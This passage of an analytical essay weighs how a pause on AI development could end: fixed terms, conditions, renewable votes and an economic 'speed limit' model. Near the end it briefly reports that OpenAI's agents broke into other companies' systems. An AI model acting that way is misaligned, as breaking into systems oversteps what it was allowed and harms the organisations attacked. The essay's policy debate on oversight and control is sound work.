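The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, while the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 would ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The letter covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the ban covers only superintelligence, which nobody has built. Companies could therefore keep training larger models under the ban until someone decided that the next one might be superintelligent.

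A six-month pause could easily end with nothing decided. If a legislature has a 5% chance of finishing its work each month, it has only a 26% chance of finishing within six months and an 84% chance within three years. In the 2023 debate, the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies needed longer than that to prepare their next large model anyway. When the pause ended, everyone would be roughly where they had started, except that countries outside it would have caught up and companies would have faster chips for a sudden jump in capability.

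A fixed term also rewards companies for stalling, because development resumes if nobody decides anything. Cambridge avoided this problem in 1976 because its council was willing to extend the moratorium when the review board needed more time. A term that legislators can renew therefore gives companies less reason to stall than one that expires automatically.

The conditions in the superintelligence statement have the opposite problem. The statement doesn't specify who would declare a scientific consensus, how many scientists would have to agree, or whether those employed by AI companies would count. The evidence would also be hard to get. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can't account for unknown ways an advanced system might fail, so they would use an amount of computing to trigger a pause instead. Lifting the ban raises the same difficulty, because a system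 could pass every available test and still be unsafe. Researchers also couldn't test a superintelligence while the ban prevented anyone from building one, so they would have to rely on theory and weaker models.

Public support is easier to measure, but certifying it is still difficult. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the sponsor's poll found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Results in other polls on AI have shifted by almost 20 points when pollsters changed the alternative on offer, so each side could commission a survey that favors its position. A referendum would settle the question of public support within one country, but people everywhere would bear the risk.

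| Rule for ending the pause | If nobody reaches a decision | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Development resumes | Companies |
| Fixed term that legislators can renew | Development resumes unless a majority votes to extend | Companies, but in full view of voters |
| Condition with no end date | The pause continues | People who want a permanent ban |
| Condition with a latest end date | The pause continues until that date | Opponents of AI at first, companies near the end |

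Conditions for ending a pause tend to guarantee less when anyone can check them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Congress could tell whether it had created an agency, but the agency might have ten employees and no access to the laboratories. OpenAI set a more demanding condition for ending its September pause, that it be confident in additional safeguards, but only OpenAI can say when that condition has been met.

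If the purpose of a pause is to allow a democratic decision, the pause can end when that decision is made. A law could keep the pause in force until the legislature has published advice from its testers, heard from a citizens' assembly and voted on permanent rules. It could also set a date when the pause ends unless legislators vote to extend it. Anyone could check whether these steps had been taken, and neither side would need to prove that superintelligence is safe. The legislators might still rush through the steps or vote badly. For someone who mainly fears extinction, even a properly conducted vote is not enough, and the pause should end only when the safety condition is met.

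### The speed-limit model

A regulator could instead decide repeatedly, as evidence arrives, how far AI may advance. In *Technology Speed Limits*, MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this approach mathematically, with one regulator and one company. In each period, the company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. Nobody is sure whether scaling it up will help society or harm it.

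People learn about the technology by doing, since wider use or further development reveals its effects, and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, either because others bear part of the harm or because it receives an outsized share of the gains.

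An adaptive speed limit is one of many taxes and rules the regulator could impose. In each period, the regulator uses what it knows to work out how far it would develop the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go further. Within that cap, the company may do as it likes and pays no tax. The cap can rise as evidence arrives but can never fall, and a pause is a period in which it does not rise.

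In a simple example, each unit of technology is worth 1 to society if the technology is good and costs 3 if it is bad. The company gets the same benefit but bears only a third of the harm. If both believe that the chance of a good technology is 60%, society expects to lose 0.6 per unit (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3), while the company expects to gain 0.2 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1). The company wants to expand, and the cap stops it. If the company then privately learns that the chance is only 40%, it expects to lose 0.2 and stops of its own accord, without the regulator having to learn what it knows. (The example ignores the value of anything they might learn later.)

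The first theorem is that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the company privately learns and however much risk it likes to take. If the company has no private information, the best a regulator can do is control the technology directly, and the cap achieves the same result. If the company has private information and chooses to go slower than the cap, society benefits, because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, and news bad enough to worry the company should worry society more.

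The second theorem shows that, among the rules that give this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have reason to replace, whatever happens. The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels. A legislature that promises a six-month pause may well want to break that promise when the six months are over, whereas a speed limit commits it only to what it will still think best.

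Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider gaining time for institutions, which is a simple version of the argument for a pause. In their model, a bad technology can become good at some rate as societies pass laws or researchers find remedies, and the rate is lower for more advanced technology. Their results still hold with this addition. But the model takes the rate as given, while supporters and sceptics of a pause disagree about whether extra time produces better institutions. If nobody works on laws or remedies, the rate is close to zero and the only remaining benefit of waiting is learning.

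The model's assumptions fit rival states poorly. Its regulator can impose an unlimited penalty on the company, which no government can do to another nuclear power. The regulator can also see how far the technology has advanced, whereas China and the United States would need inspectors to know this about each other. The model also assumes that society's gains and losses depend only on what the one company does. But a country that stays below its own cap can still suffer from a rival's dangerous system, or lose a lead it valued. Going slower than the cap might then harm the country, so the reasoning behind the first theorem no longer works.

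Elections are a problem for the second theorem even within one country, because the model's regulator can learn new facts but has fixed preferences, and a new president may have different ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where the limits should be, who sets them and how they are enforced. They thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful AI had not caused significant harm. But the current version of their paper is dated 2 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems.

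### The fear of a permanent pause

Opponents often worry that a pause would never end. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett (not the author of *The Closing Window*) pointed to regulation that almost ended the construction of nuclear power stations for decades, and to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified crops is another example. Regulators have a reason to be overcautious, because people blame them for accidents but seldom for benefits that never arrived.

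The losses from a permanent pause could be very large. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. It also gives a chance of more than 50% that, without AI, civilisation would collapse or be well on the way to collapse within a century, for example because of engineered diseases. These numbers are rough guesses, but someone with similar estimates could support a short pause and still regard a permanent one as a disaster.

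A permanent pause would also be hard to maintain. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model by a factor of three each year, the slowest of the estimates, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 2 × 10²¹ after ten years to keep out the same models. Inspectors who began with a few huge data centres would end up checking much smaller machines. Governments could slow the improvement in methods by restricting research, but then they would have to monitor researchers. *Pause For Thought* argues that a pause is more likely to collapse than to lead to a world dictatorship, because people would lose patience once the rules affected their laptops. If it collapsed suddenly, companies could use years of accumulated chips and ideas at once.

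Long before that, a pause could concentrate power. It would protect the companies that already have the best models from new competitors. Barnett's plan would have governments track AI researchers and interview them regularly, and fit chips with location trackers that owners can't switch off. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them access through large cloud companies instead. This would make the chips easier to track but leave small buyers dependent on those companies. He also warns that states may refuse to open their military data centres to inspectors. Armed forces could then keep developing AI that civilians are not allowed to develop, with even less public scrutiny than AI companies receive now.

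Several of the proposed safeguards would narrow what a pause forbids. Barnett would let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous, and would allow small training runs and some training in safe, specialised fields. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, suggested pausing only until governments had set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would examine the most advanced models closely and approve small ones quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the computing limit regularly, with independent audits to check compliance. The panel would need the power to raise the limit as well as lower it, because otherwise the pause could only get stricter.

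Regular votes on renewal are the most direct protection against a pause that lasts because nobody ends it. They require elected legislators to decide whether to continue the pause and to defend that choice. They don't guarantee that it ends, since Swiss legislators have voted on every extension of their ban and have kept it for 21 years. The powers to search data centres and question researchers could have expiry dates separate from the pause's, so that governments would have to ask for them again to keep them after AI development resumed.
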